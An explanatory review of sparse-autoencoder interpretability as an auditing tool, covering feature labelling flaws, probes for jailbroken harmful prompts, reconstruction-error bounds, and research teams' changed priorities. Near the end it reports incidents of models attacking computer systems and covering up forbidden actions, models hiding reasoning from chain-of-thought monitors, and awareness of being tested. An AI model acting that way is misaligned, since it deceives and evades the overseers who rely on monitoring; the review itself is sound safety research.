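A high average label score can hide poor labels on the features that are active most often. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, point out that the usual average counts every feature equally, however often it is active. Suppose that 9,900 of an SAE's 10,000 features each detect one rare pair of words, are active on one token in 100,000, and have a label score of 0.9. The other 100 features are each active on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.89. Weighted by how often each feature is active,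 the average is 0.10, because a typical token activates about 50 of the low-scoring features and none of the others.

### Concepts the dictionary lacks

A missing feature leads to the opposite mistake. The auditor looks for religion among the active features, finds nothing, and wrongly clears the model.

To measure how much an SAE can miss, Korznikov and colleagues tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance.

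An SAE can explain all the variance in a model's activations without finding the concepts behind them. Suppose "religion stated" is the direction (1, 0), "formal letter" is (0, 1), and the two always occur together at strength 1 in the training data. The activation is then (1, 1), and an SAE can rebuild it perfectly from a single direction halfway between the two, with an activity of 1.41. Using the two true features would take a total activity of 2, so the sparsity penalty favours the merged feature. An auditor who labelled that feature "formal letter" would miss that it also carries religion.

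Random controls address the related concern that features and their labels reflect the method more than the model. One such control is an SAE trained on a model with random weights. That model has learned nothing about religion or reasoning, so any convincing label for one of its features must come from patterns in the text or from the labelling procedure. A label score from a trained model means little unless it is clearly higher than the score from such a control.

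Dictionaries of different sizes also divide concepts differently. A small one might have a single feature for religion, and a larger one separate features for Islam, Judaism and Hinduism, so removing "the religion feature" would be a different experiment in each. A 2025 paper by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues concludes that *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

A general feature can also fail to activate on inputs where a more specific one activates instead, which researchers call feature absorption. The feature labelled "religion" might then be inactive on the applications from Hindus. If those are the ones the model rejects, an auditor watching that feature would see nothing wrong. Smith and colleagues refer to a long survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, for further flaws.

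### SAE features against plain probes

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so researchers test SAEs on tasks that simpler tools can also do. Smith and colleagues used them to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training) and some that looked harmful but weren't. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks not used in training. They expected SAEs to do well because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

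A linear probe on the raw activations generalized better than the SAE features, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features fit the training data and passed a test on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new ones.

An auditor who relied on one feature for harmful intent would therefore have missed harmful requests that were clearly identifiable from the model's activations. Smith and colleagues aren't sure why the feature missed them. The SAE may have learned the concept badly or lacked some of its components. Harmful intent may also be a blend of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single feature for it.

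Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made similar comparisons on many different datasets, under conditions that should have favoured SAEs, such as scarce data and corrupted labels. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the collection's performance. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Much of the literature on unfaithful reasoning could be misleading in the same way, because it often compares against a weak text monitor or none at all.

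Marks, who worked on both the auditing game and the professor-and-nurse classifier, argued in the comments on DeepMind's post that these experiments don't really test SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

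Another commenter suggested that the SAE may have found the concept of harm that the model uses, which differs slightly from the benchmark's. The model's concept would be more useful for finding an omitted reason. The probing results can't rule this out, but someone would have to show that the SAE's version predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses, better than the benchmark's version does.

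### What the reconstruction leaves out

Part of the shortfall comes from information that the SAE's features don't capture. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This lowered the score by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. This suggests that a reconstruction can seem almost complete on one dataset and still omit information that matters on another.

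When an auditor checks whether a model left religion out of its stated reasoning, the religion feature may capture only part of religion's influence. The auditor would then underestimate how much religion mattered by removing only that feature.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose a test for when a reconstruction is good enough. They measure how badly a model predicts text, in bits per token. A model that gave every token in Llama-3-8B's vocabulary the same probability would score 16.97. An SAE passes at a given layer if the following upper limit on the original model's loss is below that figure:

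limit = proxy loss + reconstruction gap + 17 × uncovered share + sampling margin

The proxy loss is the model's loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction. The gap is the average difference between that loss and the original model's on the same passage. The uncovered share is the fraction of test passages that need a feature absent from a separate calibration sample. Each such passage can add at most about 17 bits. The sampling margin shrinks as researchers test more passages.

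| Layer | Proxy loss | Gap | Limit with no sampling margin | Same top prediction as the original | Passages needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 26.3 | 1% | never passes |
| 12 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 19.3 | 15% | never passes |
| 16 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 17.05 | 18% | never passes |
| 20 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 36% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 10.7 | 47% | 150,000 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 67% | 10,000 |

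The last column is for a stricter version of the test, whose margin allows for every possible selection of the same number of features.

The test is easy to pass. At layer 20, the SAE passes even though the model running on its reconstruction matches the original model's top prediction only 36 percent of the time. Failing it isn't conclusive either, because the limit counts the damage twice, in the proxy loss and again in the gap. At layer 16, the proxy loss of 10.7 is much worse than the original model's 5.3 but far better than giving every token equal probability. The researchers also kept only a fixed number of the strongest features, regardless of how the SAE was trained to select features, which may have made some layers look worse than they are.

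One of their prompts states that every violinist is a musician, that no musician is completely silent on stage, and that Mira is a violinist. The model has to finish "Therefore, Mira is not completely". With the layer 24 reconstruction it still predicts "silent", and the strongest features promote words such as "silence" and "quiet". With the layer 12 reconstruction it predicts an exclamation mark, and the features promote fragments like "isses".

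A similar prompt about an enzyme shows that readable features aren't enough. At layer 24 the features promote "dissolve" and "soluble", which fit the topic well, but the model predicts "a" where the original predicted the start of "insoluble".

The early layers do badly because their reconstructions are less accurate and the many layers that follow amplify the errors. In GPT-2 Small, the limits hardly differ between layers, so the pattern depends on the model and its SAEs.

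Where it does hold, it makes an omitted cause harder to find. The J-lens finds unstated intermediate steps mainly in the middle layers, where the Llama SAEs do poorly. The SAEs do best near the end, where activations are mostly about the next word.

In Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's calibration results, about a quarter of the test passages needed at least one feature that had not appeared in the 280,000 tokens of text used to collect features. With 2.24 million tokens, the share fell to 0.3 percent. An auditor who labels only the features active in a small sample may therefore have no label for an important feature.

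### What can rescue a doubtful feature

SAEs can still be useful, and their critics don't claim otherwise. Their clearest advantage is that they can reveal something nobody thought to look for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmless from harmful prompts detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the formatting, which also made the linear probe more reliable, so the comparison between the two methods was somewhat unfair to the SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar data flaws without an SAE, by looking at the text on which a linear probe scored highest.

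Marks sees more value in cases where no labelled data isolates the unwanted concept, such as the professor-and-nurse classifier. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well there. This makes the original result less impressive, though not every bias has a short list of words to delete. The surname and college clues in loan and job applications would be much harder to remove that way.

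Better training also helps. DeepMind's researchers closed about half of the gap between their SAEs and the linear probe by fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data. A small change to the sparsity penalty largely removed the features active on more than a tenth of all tokens, with little loss of reconstruction quality. The researchers also praise Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design that makes substantial progress on absorption. However, these gains don't always make an SAE more useful in practice. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, lower reconstruction loss may not be a good guide to how well an SAE does on the tasks people care about.

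Ablation has pitfalls, but with good controls it can show that a direction influenced the loan decision even when the feature's label is doubtful. The auditor can then test the label by editing the application. If the feature represents religion, it should stop activating when the auditor deletes the sentence about religion but stay active when the auditor only rewords it.

This kind of check is just as necessary for natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions are easy to read but sometimes made up. A detector that works can also become unreliable if developers train a model against it.

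### Why two research teams changed course

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind's team was giving SAE research a lower priority. That December, team members described a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Disappointed by the field's progress towards completely reverse-engineering neural networks, including their own, they had given it up as their main goal.

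The reconstruction error of SAEs showed no sign of going away. Larger dictionaries kept revealing new concepts in what smaller ones had left as error, so the error couldn't all be noise from overlapping directions. Self-repair after ablations made it hard to get clear results from interventions.

The researchers also criticised their own earlier methods. For much of 2024 they had judged SAEs by how accurately a given number of active features could rebuild an activation, but nobody could say what a particular error meant for anything they wanted to do. They learned more from tasks with a measurable outcome, such as recovering a hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt would stop a behaviour.

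Nanda and colleagues now try the simplest methods first, including reading the chain of thought. As an example, they cite the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where they report that the best way to suppress the model's awareness of being tested was to use a direction derived from a single pair of prompts, and that SAE features did no better. They also write that working with a model's internals doesn't seem inherently more rigorous than working with its text, though they had assumed it was.

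They still recommend SAEs for discovering unexpected things, and they don't rule out that the ambitious programme could succeed. They are also wary of their own replacement for it. They note that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark but fail on real deception. A tool for finding omissions could have the same problem if researchers tune it on planted hints.

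A year later, Anthropic's team described its own shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these work together. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of detail. A complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable.

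Lindsey emphasizes the need for this research more than disappointment with its results. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so their chains of thought may become less useful for catching trouble. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at working this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, have also created demand for investigations into what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators can often answer that with a partial description of what happened inside the model, if it is accurate on the point in dispute.

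In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons in modern models can be understood as they are, without a second network to untangle them. The evidence includes an older image model whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

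A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparsely active and that short descriptions can predict when they are active. If this holds up, auditors could read the neurons directly, without reconstruction error. They would still need to test the labels. One neuron in the study usually represents Colorado but occasionally represents tornadoes, so an auditor who knew only the first meaning would misread it when the second applied.
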